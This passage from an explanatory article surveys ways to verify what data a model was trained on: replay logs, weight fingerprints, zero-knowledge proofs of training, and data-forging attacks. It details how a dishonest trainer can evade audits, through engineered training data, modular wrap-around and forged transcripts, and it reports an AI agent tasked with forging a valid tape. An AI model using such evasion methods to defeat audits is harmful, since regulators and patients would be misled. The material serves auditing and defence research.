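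Deng and colleagues offer a stricter option that satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what the trainer releases. The trainer caps the length of each segment's total update at G, then adds noise to each weight with a standard deviation of at least

σ = 2G · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

ε and δ set the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values mean more privacy. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7G. G limits the length of the whole update, but the noise is added to each weight separately, so in a model with 10 million weights the total noise would be about 30,000 times as long as the longest update allowed. The guarantee would hold, but a checkpoint with that much noise could hardly pass the accuracy test.

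### Replaying on the trainer's own machine

Training Witnesses, the system that Liu and Sharma published in 2026, goes back to replay but keeps it on the trainer's side. Special software runs alongside the training and writes a signed log, which the paper calls a tape. At every training step, the software:

1. records fingerprints of the current weights, the optimizer's running averages and the batch;
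2. lets the step run and records fingerprints of the new weights and averages;
3. computes a random number from a hash of the tape so far, including these fingerprints, to decide whether to check the step (the experiments used a 1% chance);
4. if so, restores the old state, reruns the step with the declared program and batch, and compares the results.

As in the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, the draw comes only after the trainer has committed to its result. The trainer also can't keep restarting until it gets a lucky draw, because the verifier issues a number for each run in advance and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

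The verifier receives the tape, the starting state and the final weights, but not the records or the intermediate checkpoints. It checks the signatures, confirms that each step begins where the previous one ended, and looks for the final model's fingerprint on the tape. It needs only a hash of the training program, not the program itself. The software also measures the program's size, because a trainer could otherwise hide a dataset inside the program and declare harmless-looking batches.

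The tape contains very little of the model itself, only one weight for each step checked and a few more for each checkpoint the trainer publishes. For extra security, Liu and Sharma suggest an option to also record the model's most likely next tokens for every training input. This would be a poor choice for private text, because if the model has memorised a record, those tokens may be the record's own words.

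### Fingerprinting the weights

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the software first shrinks them with a projection. It multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a fixed set of random columns, which are all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, and hashes the result:

r = θQ, with QᵀQ = I

Here θ is the row, Q contains the columns, and the second equation expresses the columns' lengths and the angles between them. For example, projecting a row of three weights, (3, 1, 2), onto a single column, (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), gives 3 × 2/3 + 1 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 10/3. If the trainer changes only one weight, the projection changes. To keep it at 10/3, the trainer has to change at least two weights so that their effects cancel, for example to (4, 0, 2).

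In general, if Q has l columns, a change that leaves the projection intact must alter at least l + 1 weights in any row it changes, so a cheater can't avoid detection by altering only a handful of weights. When the software checks a step, it also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly, which is more likely to catch a change that affects many weights.

The proof's worst-case guarantee is still weak. Suppose Q has 100 columns and the trainer changes only 101 of 100 million weights in one step. The chance that the software checks that step and picks one of those weights is about one in a hundred million. Most cheating with data would be easier to catch, because an extra record changes the gradient and therefore the optimizer's running averages, which a replay compares in full.

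Experiments also support the fingerprint. Liu and Sharma tried to change a finished model's behaviour on chosen passages while keeping the same projection, and the software detected every attempt. At a 1% checking rate, it also detected inserted, removed and swapped training text almost every time, for any amount of altered text that earlier research had found was enough to plant harmful behaviour.

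### More checking without more disclosure

The chance of catching a cheat depends on the number of false steps, as it does when the verifier replays steps. Suppose the hospital trains on the 40 forbidden charts in a run of 50 epochs with 400 steps each. If it spreads the charts over 40 batches in every epoch, 2,000 steps are false, and checking 1% of the steps is practically certain to catch one. If it puts all the charts in one batch per epoch, only 50 steps are false and the chance falls to 39%. Checking 10% of the steps raises the chance to 99.5%.

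A regulator that replayed a tenth of the steps itself would see 99.5% of the patients' charts by the end of the run. With Training Witnesses, the same amount of checking takes more computing time but shows the regulator no charts. This largely removes the trade-off between catching cheats and exposing records, at least for the replays.

The system also has fairly low overhead. Liu and Sharma trained a language model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs and checked 1% of the steps. Training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. They measured this over 100 million tokens, a small fraction of a full training run. The tape is large, but the verifier can check it as it arrives, on a single processor core and without storing it.

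### Who watches the software?

All this depends on software that runs on the trainer's computer, where the trainer controls the memory, the storage and the other programs. The regulator has to trust that the software ran the replays and that nobody copied its signing keys.

Liu and Sharma describe two ways to secure the software. One is to have it produce a cryptographic proof of its own work, which would be much slower. The version they built uses white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that someone who can read all of it still can't extract its keys or change what it does. They assume the trainer can't defeat the scrambling, and they don't claim it is completely secure. Parts of the system share a Python session with the trainer's code, and the protection there is "best-effort".

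Liu and Sharma tested this assumption by giving the software to an AI agent running the language model Kimi K3 and asking it to produce a valid tape for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent hadn't succeeded after eight hours. This is only light evidence, as they acknowledge by noting that they haven't had a full professional audit. A trainer with a valuable secret could spend months trying, and a single success would let it sign any tape. The assumption may be good enough for checking published research, where most people are honest and the stakes are modest. A regulator checking a company with a strong reason to cheat would need stronger assurance.

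### Looking up a record on the tape

Unlike the watermarks and the tests on checkpoints, the tape can help check the hospital's actual claim. A verifier can use it to check for either the presence or the absence of a given text in the training data. If the hospital declares a forbidden chart, a search of the tape will find the chart's fingerprint. If the hospital trains on the chart without declaring it, the replay of that step fails. A patient who refused could therefore give her chart to the regulator and get a clear answer, whereas a test of the model's memory gives only a score.

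The search works on short passages. The software slides a window along the text, 32 tokens at a time in the paper's example code, and computes a number for each position:

Hᵣ = dᵣ · aᴸ⁻¹ + dᵣ₊₁ · aᴸ⁻² + … + dᵣ₊ₗ₋₁ (mod p)

The d's are the numbers that stand for the tokens, L is the length of the window, a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. "Mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. With L = 3, a = 10 and p = 97, the tokens 4, 2, 7 give 427, which leaves a remainder of 39. The window then moves along by one token to 2, 7, 5, which gives 275 and leaves a remainder of 81. Anyone with a copy of the text can compute the same numbers and look for them on the tape.

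The search finds only exact wording, so it would miss a chart if the hospital had paraphrased it or changed a word in every line before training. A negative answer means the passage was absent, but the patient's information could still have been there in another form.

As with unsalted hashes, the same search works for anyone who has a record and access to the tape, such as an insurer with a copy of a patient's chart. Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard compares the fingerprints with a library of known texts and lists the matches. This helps catch a developer that trained on exam questions, but it could also reveal the make-up of a dataset the developer wanted to keep secret.

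The formula gives away more than presence or absence. Neighbouring windows share all but one token at each end, so someone who knows the first token of one window can calculate the last token of the next:

dᵣ₊ₗ = Hᵣ₊₁ − a · Hᵣ + aᴸ · dᵣ (mod p)

In the example, this is 81 − 10 × 39 + 1,000 × 4 = 3,691, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 97, matching the fourth token. A reader who knows how a chart begins, perhaps because every chart starts with the same printed form, could work out the rest this way, token by token.

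If the prime p is large, the reader doesn't need to know the beginning of the text. The language models in the experiments had a vocabulary of 100,288 tokens, so the reader can try each one as the first token. If p has 18 digits, a wrong guess will almost certainly give a result far too large to be a token, which leaves only the right one. The paper defines each step's record as containing these numbers in order. A verifier that receives them in that form, and knows a and p, could recover most of the training text without seeing any of the data records.

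The public leaderboard is safer in this respect because it stores the numbers in a compact table that returns only yes or no. But the website that checks the tape receives the full version first. Mixing a secret key into the numbers would stop outsiders from doing the calculation or running searches. Someone would then have to hold the key and answer the regulator's questions. If the hospital did this, it would also have to prove that its answers were true.

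## Can a zero-knowledge proof replace the replay?

Liu and Sharma's tape keeps the charts at the hospital, but the regulator has to trust software that runs on the hospital's own computers. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trust. The hospital trains its model and then computes a mathematical proof that it followed the declared procedure. The regulator can check the proof without seeing the charts or the weights, and would catch a false one even if the hospital controlled every machine involved. But proving a training step takes far more computation than running it.

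Jia and colleagues had suggested multi-party computation instead, but that is expensive too. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) estimates that using it to train an eight-layer image classifier, with protection against cheating participants, could take up to 5 petabytes of communication and cost $450,000 in network fees. With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital does nearly all the work alone and sends the regulator a fairly small file.

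### What the proof guarantees

The hospital first publishes hiding commitments to its dataset D and its trained model M. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write the claim to be proved as three equations:

C_M = Com(M; r)

C_D = Com(D; ρ)

M = Train(D)

The two commitments on the left and the training program are public. The hospital proves that it knows a dataset, a model and two salts, r and ρ, that satisfy all three equations, and it keeps all four secret. A proof system for this must have three properties:

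- **Completeness:** if the hospital really did train M on D with that program, the regulator accepts the proof.
- **Soundness:** if it didn't, the regulator rejects the proof, except with a chance too small to matter. This assumes the hospital can't break the underlying cryptography.
- **Zero knowledge:** the regulator learns nothing except that the claim is true. The formal test is whether somebody who had never seen the charts could produce messages that the regulator couldn't tell from the real ones. If so, the real messages can't be giving away anything about the charts.

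### One training step as equations

Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts a patient's result y by multiplying a lab value x by w. The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is ¼. With w = 2, x = 3 and y = 10, one training step changes the weight to w′ = 5:

| Part of the step | Equation | With the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | p = w · x | 6 = 2 × 3 |
| Error | e = p − y | −4 = 6 − 10 |
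| Backward pass | g = e · x | −12 = −4 × 3 |
| Update | 4 · (w − w′) = g | 4 × (2 − 5) = −12 |

Multiplying the update by four removes the fraction. The regulator sees only commitments to the numbers, and the proof shows that the committed numbers satisfy all four equations. The hospital can't commit to a new weight other than 5, because no other value satisfies the equations.

A real network needs many more equations of the same kind. Some operations aren't made up of additions and multiplications, so they need other methods. For example, to show that c is the larger of a and b, the trainer proves that (c − a) · (c − b) = 0 and that neither c − a nor c − b is negative. For an exponential, the trainer proves that the input and output appear in the same row of a public table.

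The protocol of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, called ZkAudit, fits these steps into a full training run:

1. The trainer publishes a commitment to each record.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training uses the records, so the trainer can't pick an order that steers the model.
3. For each batch, the trainer proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update.
4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

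Each proof has to start from the weights that the previous one ended with. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* by Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), every step proof contains a hash of the weights before the step and a hash of the weights after it, and the first must match the second hash in the previous proof. The trainer then merges the proofs two at a time, by proving that it has checked both and found them valid, until a single proof covers the run. The trainer can also keep secret which records each batch used. It shows inside the proof that they belong to the Merkle tree, so the regulator doesn't even see the neighbouring hashes that an ordinary Merkle check reveals.

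A full proof covers every step, so the hospital gains nothing by putting all 40 forbidden charts in one batch. It also gives the regulator no intermediate checkpoints to attack. But the proof only shows that the model was trained on the committed dataset. If the hospital commits to the forbidden charts along with the others, the proof still passes, so the regulator needs separate evidence about what the committed records are.

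### Checking a long sum from one point

The regulator can't check billions of equations one by one, even in hidden form. Several of these systems use sumcheck, a method that turns a claim about a long sum into a claim about a single value.

Suppose the trainer has four secret numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, and claims that they add up to 17. The formula

T(a, b) = 3 − a + 2b + 3ab

gives the four numbers when a and b are each 0 or 1. The trainer commits to T, and then:

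1. The trainer adds up T over both values of b and sends the result, 8 + a. The verifier tries a = 0 and a = 1, gets 8 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 17.
2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 4. The formula 8 + a gives 12, so T(4, 0) and T(4, 1) should add up to 12. The trainer sends T(4, b) = −1 + 14b, which gives −1 and 13, and these do add up to 12.
3. The verifier picks a random value for b, say 3. The last formula gives 41. The trainer now only has to prove that the committed T has the value 41 at the point (4, 3).

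A trainer that claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false formula in the first round, such as 8 + 2a. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula gives the right value only if the verifier happens to pick the crossing point. In real systems, the verifier picks from about 2²⁵⁵ values. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million numbers takes 20 rounds.

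*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses sumcheck for matrix multiplication, where every entry of the result is a sum of products. The formulas in the example reveal something about the secret numbers, so a zero-knowledge version has to hide the formulas too. *zkLoRA* also replaces the verifier's random picks with hashes of the messages so far. The trainer can't predict or choose the hashes, so it can write the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

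### Why the proof covers slightly different arithmetic

The equations work with whole numbers, but weights are usually fractions. Fixed-point arithmetic, the usual solution, multiplies every number by the same scale factor and rounds. With a factor of 1,000, a weight of 0.5 becomes 500, a gradient of 0.37 becomes 370 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 10. The update is 10 × 370 = 3,700, which contains the factor twice. Dividing by 1,000 gives 3.7, or 4 after rounding, so the new weight is 496.

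The trainer has to prove that it rounded correctly. To show that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, ZkAudit uses this equation, where r is a remainder:

2a + c = 2c · b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

In the example, 2 × 3,700 + 1,000 = 8,400, which equals 2,000 × 4 + 400. Always rounding down would be simpler, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that this reduced the accuracy of image classifiers by about 10 percentage points. With proper rounding and a scale factor of 32,768, accuracy was only 0.5 to 0.7 points below that of ordinary training. A larger scale factor gives more precision, but each doubling roughly doubled the proving time.

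Proof systems also keep only remainders modulo a large prime, which a dishonest trainer can exploit. Suppose the prime is 97 and the trainer has to round 12/5, which is 2.4. The right answer is b = 2, with r = 9, since 2 × 12 + 5 and 10 × 2 + 9 both equal 29. But b = 12 also passes with r = 6, because 10 × 12 + 6 = 126, which wraps around to 29 when divided by 97 and reduced to its remainder. To prevent this, the trainer must prove that every number stays within a range too small to wrap around. Melissaris and colleagues found that some earlier proofs of training had gaps that let a trainer cheat, and they warn that wrap-around threatens proofs of machine learning in general.

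Even a sound fixed-point proof doesn't describe what an ordinary GPU did. GPUs use floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order of addition, while fixed-point sums are the same in any order. If the hospital trained its model in the usual way and then repeated the run in fixed-point to prove it, the two runs would diverge and the proof would be about the second model. The hospital could sell the second model instead, which should be nearly as accurate. That would be harder for a developer that had already spent $100 million on a floating-point run.

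### From ten minutes for a tiny model to fine-tuning

According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Garg and colleagues defined the zero-knowledge proof of training and made early measurements of which parts use the most resources. Their 2023 system handled logistic regression, a simple method for yes-or-no predictions. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that, for a model with about 1,000 weights, the system took an hour to produce the commitment and ten minutes to produce the proof, which was 350 megabytes.

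Work moved on to neural networks in 2024 with two systems, ZkAudit and Kaizen. ZkAudit needed up to 328 seconds to prove one training step on one picture, for an image classifier with 3.5 million weights (a count given by Liang and colleagues). Checking the proof took a hundredth of a second. Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, needed 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) per step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that Kaizen left out softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, and used a simpler loss.

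Later work turned to fine-tuning language models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to a frozen weight matrix W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with a rank (thickness) of 8 together hold about 66,000. The proof has far fewer updates to cover, but the forward and backward passes still run through the frozen weights.

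Liao and colleagues' system, since renamed VeriLoRA, proves all three parts of a LoRA step. Proving a step on a single text took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for the slowest model with 13 billion, using one A100, a data-centre GPU. Making the commitments took another 156 seconds for the smaller model and 554 seconds for the larger one. Checking the proof took under four seconds.

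Akgül and colleagues report much shorter times of 16.8 seconds per step at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, on a server with two to four GPUs. Merging 10,000 step proofs took under nine minutes, and checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second. These figures need confirming, because if each proof covers a whole batch, which was normally 64 texts in their experiments, the system is over 400 times as fast per text as VeriLoRA on its smallest model. Their checks allow small deviations at every step to cover rounding and approximation errors, which gives a dishonest trainer some of the freedom that a replay tolerance does.

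### How long would a whole run take?

The table shows the reported times multiplied by the number of steps in two imaginary runs. In the first, a clinic fine-tunes a model on 300 letters, one at a time, in three passes (900 steps). The second has 20,000 steps, like the hospital's training. The VeriLoRA times include the commitments.

| System and model | Time per step | 900 steps | 20,000 steps |
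|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit, 3.5 million weights | 328 s | 3.4 days | 76 days |
| Kaizen, 10 million weights | 882 s | 9.2 days | 204 days |
| Akgül and colleagues, rank 8 | 16.8 s | 4.2 hours | 3.9 days |
| VeriLoRA, 3 billion weights | 278 s | 2.9 days | 64 days |
| VeriLoRA, slowest model with 13 billion | 803 s | 8.4 days | 186 days |

The clinic could use any of these. But the last column makes ZkAudit and VeriLoRA look faster than they would be for the hospital, because their times are for steps with one record and the hospital uses 100 charts per step. The hospital runs charts through the model 2 million times over 50 epochs. At 278 seconds each, proving this would take one GPU 17.6 years.

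The hospital wouldn't have to wait that long. Once training is over, it has the weights from the start of every step, so many GPUs can prove different steps at once. A thousand GPUs would finish in about a week and cost roughly $310,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Proving a whole batch together would probably reduce the cost somewhat, since the charts in a batch share weights. Even so, the cost is high for a hospital, though it might be acceptable for a medical product that many others will buy.

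The hospital may not need a neural network. Melissaris and colleagues built a proof for XGBoost, a widely used method that often does better than deep networks on medium-sized tables of data. XGBoost trains a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A tree sorts patients by criteria such as whether their temperature is above 38.5 °C.

Proving how the hospital built the trees would be slow, so the proof checks the finished trees against the data:

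1. It checks the model's starting score. If 10% of the patients had sepsis, this must be ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2.
2. It runs every patient through every tree and works out how the score changes.
3. For each tree, it checks that every question was the best available one for the patients who reached it, and that the scores at the ends of the branches are right.

Because the trees already exist, the third step can process them all in parallel. Dummy questions fill the gaps where training cut a branch short. Without them, the proof would reveal the trees' shape, as some earlier proofs did. A simpler version for random forests, another tree-based method, ran three to six times as fast as the closest earlier system. The fixed-point models were within 1% of the accuracy of standard XGBoost on datasets on breast cancer, credit default and forest cover.

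### Proving a score instead of the training

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving a long run by not proving the run. Their system, zkLLMPoT, shows only how well the finished model does on a test, in this order:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the average loss, and the range of acceptable results.
2. The trainer commits to its weights.
3. The auditor picks the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
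4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights give the stated score.

The trainer can't tailor the model to the test because it commits to the weights first. The proof covers one forward pass, so the compute it requires doesn't depend on the length of training.

For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. Committing to the weights of the smaller models took another two to three and a half minutes, but the trainer has to do this only once per model. They put the chance that a false score would pass below 1 in 2¹²⁷.

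The proving times are sums over separate operations, not measurements of a complete proof. Liang and colleagues timed matrix multiplication, normalization, activation functions and attention on arrays of made-up numbers with the right dimensions, then multiplied each operation's time by the number of times each model uses it. They estimated some of the times from a curve fitted to other measurements. Softmax accounts for 56% to 64% of the proving time for the smaller models.

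The proof contains nothing about the training data, the batches or the updates, although Liang and colleagues call it a proof of training. It could show a buyer that the hospital's model predicts sepsis as well as advertised, or that fine-tuning improved it. A model trained on forbidden charts could pass the same test, so the regulator can't use a good score to check consent.

### Proving a sample of steps

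Another way to save computation is to prove only some of the steps, as a replay does, but without showing the verifier any data. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose this for the largest language models. Their design works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of one training step.
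2. It sets up its GPUs so that the same step always gives exactly the same result.
3. At every step, it computes Merkle roots for six intermediate results in each layer of the model and adds them to a public chain of hashes.
4. A device on the cables between the machines separately hashes the traffic that passes through. Without it, the developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.
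5. After the auditor has sealed part of the chain, it draws a step and some entries at random. The developer reruns the step on its own GPUs and proves that the drawn entries match the hashes and follow from the declared procedure.

The proof checks the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all whole numbers, and checks the rounding with equations. Checking one multiplication followed by one addition takes about 90 equations.

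A common shortcut for checking matrix products doesn't work here. To confirm that C = A · B, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers v and compare A(Bv) with Cv, which takes much less work than multiplying the matrices again. But in floating-point arithmetic the two sides round differently, so the comparison fails even when the developer is honest. The proof therefore recomputes a random sample of entries. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 4,605 has only about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing them all, but rarer errors can go undetected, as they can in a sampled replay.

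Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the costs for the model Llama 3.1 405B, assuming a training budget of $100 million. Proving one full step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. Proving every step of a 100,000-step run would cost $1.4 billion. They suggest instead proving ten full steps and thousands of smaller pieces, which would cost about $326,000.

The developer would also spend an extra 2% to 10% on training. Most of this comes from making the GPUs' results exactly repeatable, which slowed a model with 7 billion weights by 1.6% when the texts had 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% when they had 8,192. The slowdown grows with the length of the texts, so the extra spending could exceed 10% for longer ones.

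The design could help with a claim like the hospital's without the regulator reading any charts. If a trainer uses α times as much data as it declared, an auditor who checks Q random inputs against the committed dataset catches it with probability 1 − α^(−Q). If the trainer used twice the declared data, seven checks give a 99% chance of catching it. The hospital's 40 forbidden charts among 40,000 make α only 1.001, so a 95% chance takes about 3,000 checks.

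### What nobody has built yet

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype is possible within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. Their paper is a design with cost estimates. They measured the slowdown from repeatable training but haven't built the proof system. They also list 13 open problems.

The riskiest part is proving the backward pass. Nobody has done this for a full language model in native floating-point, and the first target is a model with only a million weights. If it turns out to be impossible, the protocol will need a redesign. The protocol also needs a faster way to make attention repeatable and a fixed rule for matching the traffic on the cables to the numbers in the model. Current communication software can arrange the same numbers differently depending on its settings.

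The first version would cover only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, as well as reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres. The device on the cables can't detect traffic between GPUs inside the same machine. A run of this size might also have hundreds of random hardware errors that look like tampering.

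A better shortcut for floating-point matrices could cut the largest part of the computation needed for the proof by a factor of 10 to 100. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point to a version of sumcheck that tolerates small errors. Researchers are still working on such methods, for example in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026).

The device on the cables also creates a privacy risk that the proofs don't cover. In the strongest version of the design, the auditor owns the device. The traffic includes gradients, from which an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training records. The device is supposed to keep only hashes, but the developer has to trust that it does.

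### What the answers give away

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the answer, but the answer itself can reveal private information. In ZkAudit, the trainer proves its training once, and an auditor can then request the result of any function of the data and weights. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used this to check whether a set of flower pictures contained anything similar to a copyright holder's work, at a cost of $108. An insurer could use the same kind of check to learn whether a particular person's chart is in a dataset of sepsis patients. A function could even return the training data itself. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect a trainer to refuse that request, but less obviously harmful requests could also do harm.

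In zkLLMPoT, the auditor can test the model on a single text of its choice and learn the exact loss. Liang and colleagues offer this as a way to check whether the text was in the training data, since a low loss suggests that it was. The proof guarantees that the hospital reports the true loss, whether the request comes from a patient who refused consent or from an insurer with a copy of her chart. In both cases, the auditor has to send the chart to the hospital, because the test texts aren't secret.

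Reporting only totals doesn't prevent this. Suppose an auditor learns that the total loss on 100 charts is 320.0, and then that the total on 99 of them is 318.9. The omitted chart has a loss of 1.1, while the others average 3.2, so the model has probably seen that chart before. Yes-or-no answers also leak information, but more slowly. If the auditor can keep asking whether the loss is above a value of its choice, each answer halves the remaining range, and ten answers narrow it about a thousandfold.

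The proof system can't distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones, so the trainer and the auditor could agree on the permitted questions in advance, limit their number, or add privacy noise to the answers. These measures don't protect the patients from a buyer that receives the hospital's weights, because the buyer can test the model on any chart without asking for a proof.

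## If nobody sees the data, what is known about it?

A zero-knowledge proof shows that the hospital's model was trained on a committed dataset, but it would be just as valid if the records included charts from patients who refused consent, came from a single ward, or described people who never existed.

A regulator that replays the training reads the charts and may notice some of these problems. Once the charts are hidden, it needs other evidence about what they are.

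### Honest training on engineered data

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that a valid proof can mislead. They studied audits in which a company proves that a hidden model is accurate, fair or private. In their example, an insurer uses a model to approve or refuse claims, and saves money by refusing them. An auditor asks for proof that the model is accurate on a set of test cases. If the insurer knows the cases in advance, it can choose training data that lead the model to answer those cases correctly and refuse nearly all other claims. It then trains the model honestly. Every proof it gives is valid, because it cheated when choosing the data, before the steps that the proofs cover.

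Luck and colleagues tried this with decision trees on six public datasets, on subjects such as employment, credit and crime. They held out 30% of each dataset to represent the people the model would be used on after the audit, and used up to 1,000 other records as the audit set. In one attack, the model was over 99% accurate on the audit set and under 30% accurate on the held-out records. Another attack targeted fairness, measured as the gap between the shares of men and women who get a positive prediction. The gap was close to zero on the audit set and close to 100 percentage points on the held-out records.

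The attacks still worked when the trainer knew only part of the audit set. Two standard statistical tests regularly detected no difference between the engineered training data and the audit data. The evidence is strongest for decision trees, which can memorize their training data exactly, while the results for XGBoost and neural networks are preliminary.

Luck and colleagues also reviewed nine published schemes for such audits and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are open to this kind of attack. The published descriptions of the other three don't specify when the trainer gets the test data, but they mention public datasets, which a trainer could download beforehand.

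### Commit first, then test

The remedy is to change the order of events:

1. The trainer publishes a commitment to its finished model.
2. The auditor draws fresh test records at random from the population the model will serve.
3. The trainer proves how well the committed model does on them.

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT already has the trainer commit first. With a random draw, the auditor can also calculate how far to trust the score. If it tests n records, the measured error rate differs from the true one by δ or more with a probability of at most

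2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 records, the probability that the measured error differs from the true error by more than 2 percentage points (δ) is at most about 0.07%. Suppose the hospital claims that its model is wrong about at most 10% of patients. The regulator can accept a measured error of up to 12% and be almost certain that the true error is no more than 14%. Halving δ while keeping the same probability takes four times as many records.

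Those 10,000 test records are also patients' charts, and the hospital sees them during the test. The regulator therefore can't reuse them, and each new audit shows the hospital another 10,000 patients' charts. Luck and colleagues suggest that multi-party computation could keep the test records hidden, or that auditors could check the model continuously on its real users. They leave the overhead of both approaches to later work.

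A fresh test shows whether the model works, and it also addresses much of the worry about unrepresentative training data. If the hospital trained on a single ward, the model will probably do worse on other patients, and a test that includes enough of them will show this.

But the test can't confirm claims about the training data themselves, such as whether every patient consented. Claims of differential privacy have a similar problem. One of the nine schemes proves that the trainer added the required noise during training. That noise limits the effect of any single record, so a patient whose chart appears several times in the dataset gets less protection than the certificate states, and the test can't reveal the copies, whichever patients it uses.

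### Different records can give the same update

A transcript that passes a replay may still list the wrong records. Suppose a simple model adds two lab values to score a patient's risk of sepsis. A batch contains two patients who did not develop sepsis, with values (2, 5) and (6, 1). Both score 7, so the model makes the same error, e, on both. The gradient for each weight is the error times the lab value, so the average over the two patients is e × (4, 3). Two patients without sepsis who both had values (4, 3) would produce the same average gradient, so a transcript listing them instead would also pass.

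Two other healthy patients, with values (3, 4) and (5, 2), also score 7. The error is the same, and the average gradient is again e × (4, 3). Training on them instead moves the weights in exactly the same way, so nobody can tell from the checkpoints which pair the hospital used.

An exact match is much harder to find for a real network, because the gradients of all its weights have to agree. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a standard fully connected network, no two different single records give the same gradient. When the batch is large compared with the network's first layer, infinitely many substitute batches exist, but the known ways of constructing them can give impossible values, such as a pixel brighter than white. The researchers know of no efficient way to find realistic substitutes and suspect there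 may not be one.

A forger can instead use a near match, like the substitute batches that Thudi and colleagues described for deletion requests. This is called data forging. Large batches make forging easier because averages over many similar patients tend to resemble one another.

### Can a trainer deny having used a record?

Suppose a patient runs a membership inference test and concludes that the hospital trained its model on her chart. The hospital responds with a transcript that doesn't contain her chart, and the transcript passes a replay. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) built such transcripts for image classifiers. They succeeded for at least 98.8% of the training pictures in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. Reusing forged batches for many pictures cut the computation about a thousandfold.

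The method fails for unusual records, because nothing else in the dataset has a similar effect on the model. So the hospital would find it harder to deny using the chart of a patient with a rare condition than a typical patient's.

Suliman and colleagues doubt that these forgeries would deceive a careful verifier. They compared the errors left by data forging with the rounding differences between honest replays, using four models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the rounding differences at ordinary precision, and still about 100 times as large in bfloat16, a coarser number format that many trainers use to save time.

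Replacing one record in a batch of 100 was easier. In bfloat16, the forger's error was sometimes no larger than the rounding differences. But the results varied greatly during training, and at ordinary precision some forgeries had errors nearly 100,000 times the rounding difference. Forging is hardest when the model predicts the record badly, as it often does early in training, because the record's gradient is then large.

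To remove one patient from all 50 epochs, the hospital would have to forge 50 steps, including the early ones, which are difficult to forge. If the regulator replays a random 5% of the steps, it has about a 92% chance of checking at least one forged step, but the replay also exposes about 92% of the charts.

The regulator also has to decide how much difference to tolerate between the original training and the replay. With deterministic settings, Suliman and colleagues found no differences when they replayed training on the same type of GPU, but differences of up to about 10⁻⁶ on another type. A regulator that sets its tolerance by its own machine could therefore reject an honest hospital that used different hardware. Loosening the tolerance to avoid this makes forgery easier. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and colleagues would accept no error, which defeats the existing forgeries.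 Suliman and colleagues consider this unrealistic as a general rule, though possibly necessary for medical models.

Kong and colleagues' high success rates therefore probably depend on a tolerance that a well-informed verifier wouldn't allow. A theoretical result also suggests that good substitutes are rare. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how much of the space of possible records would give nearly the same gradient as a target record. Under certain assumptions, this volume is at most proportional to

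ε^((d − r)/2)

Here ε is the tolerance, d is the number of values in a record, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d is 10 and r is 2, dividing ε by 10 divides the limit by 10,000.

Dixit and colleagues conclude that a forger has to use unusual records, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests. But the auditor can't run those tests directly on records it isn't allowed to see. A forger also searches for a suitable record rather than drawing one at random, so a forgery may succeed even if such records are rare.

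A zero-knowledge proof rules out near matches if its equations must hold exactly. The hospital could still retrain on batches that imitate the chart's effect, so Wang and colleagues choose the batches at random.

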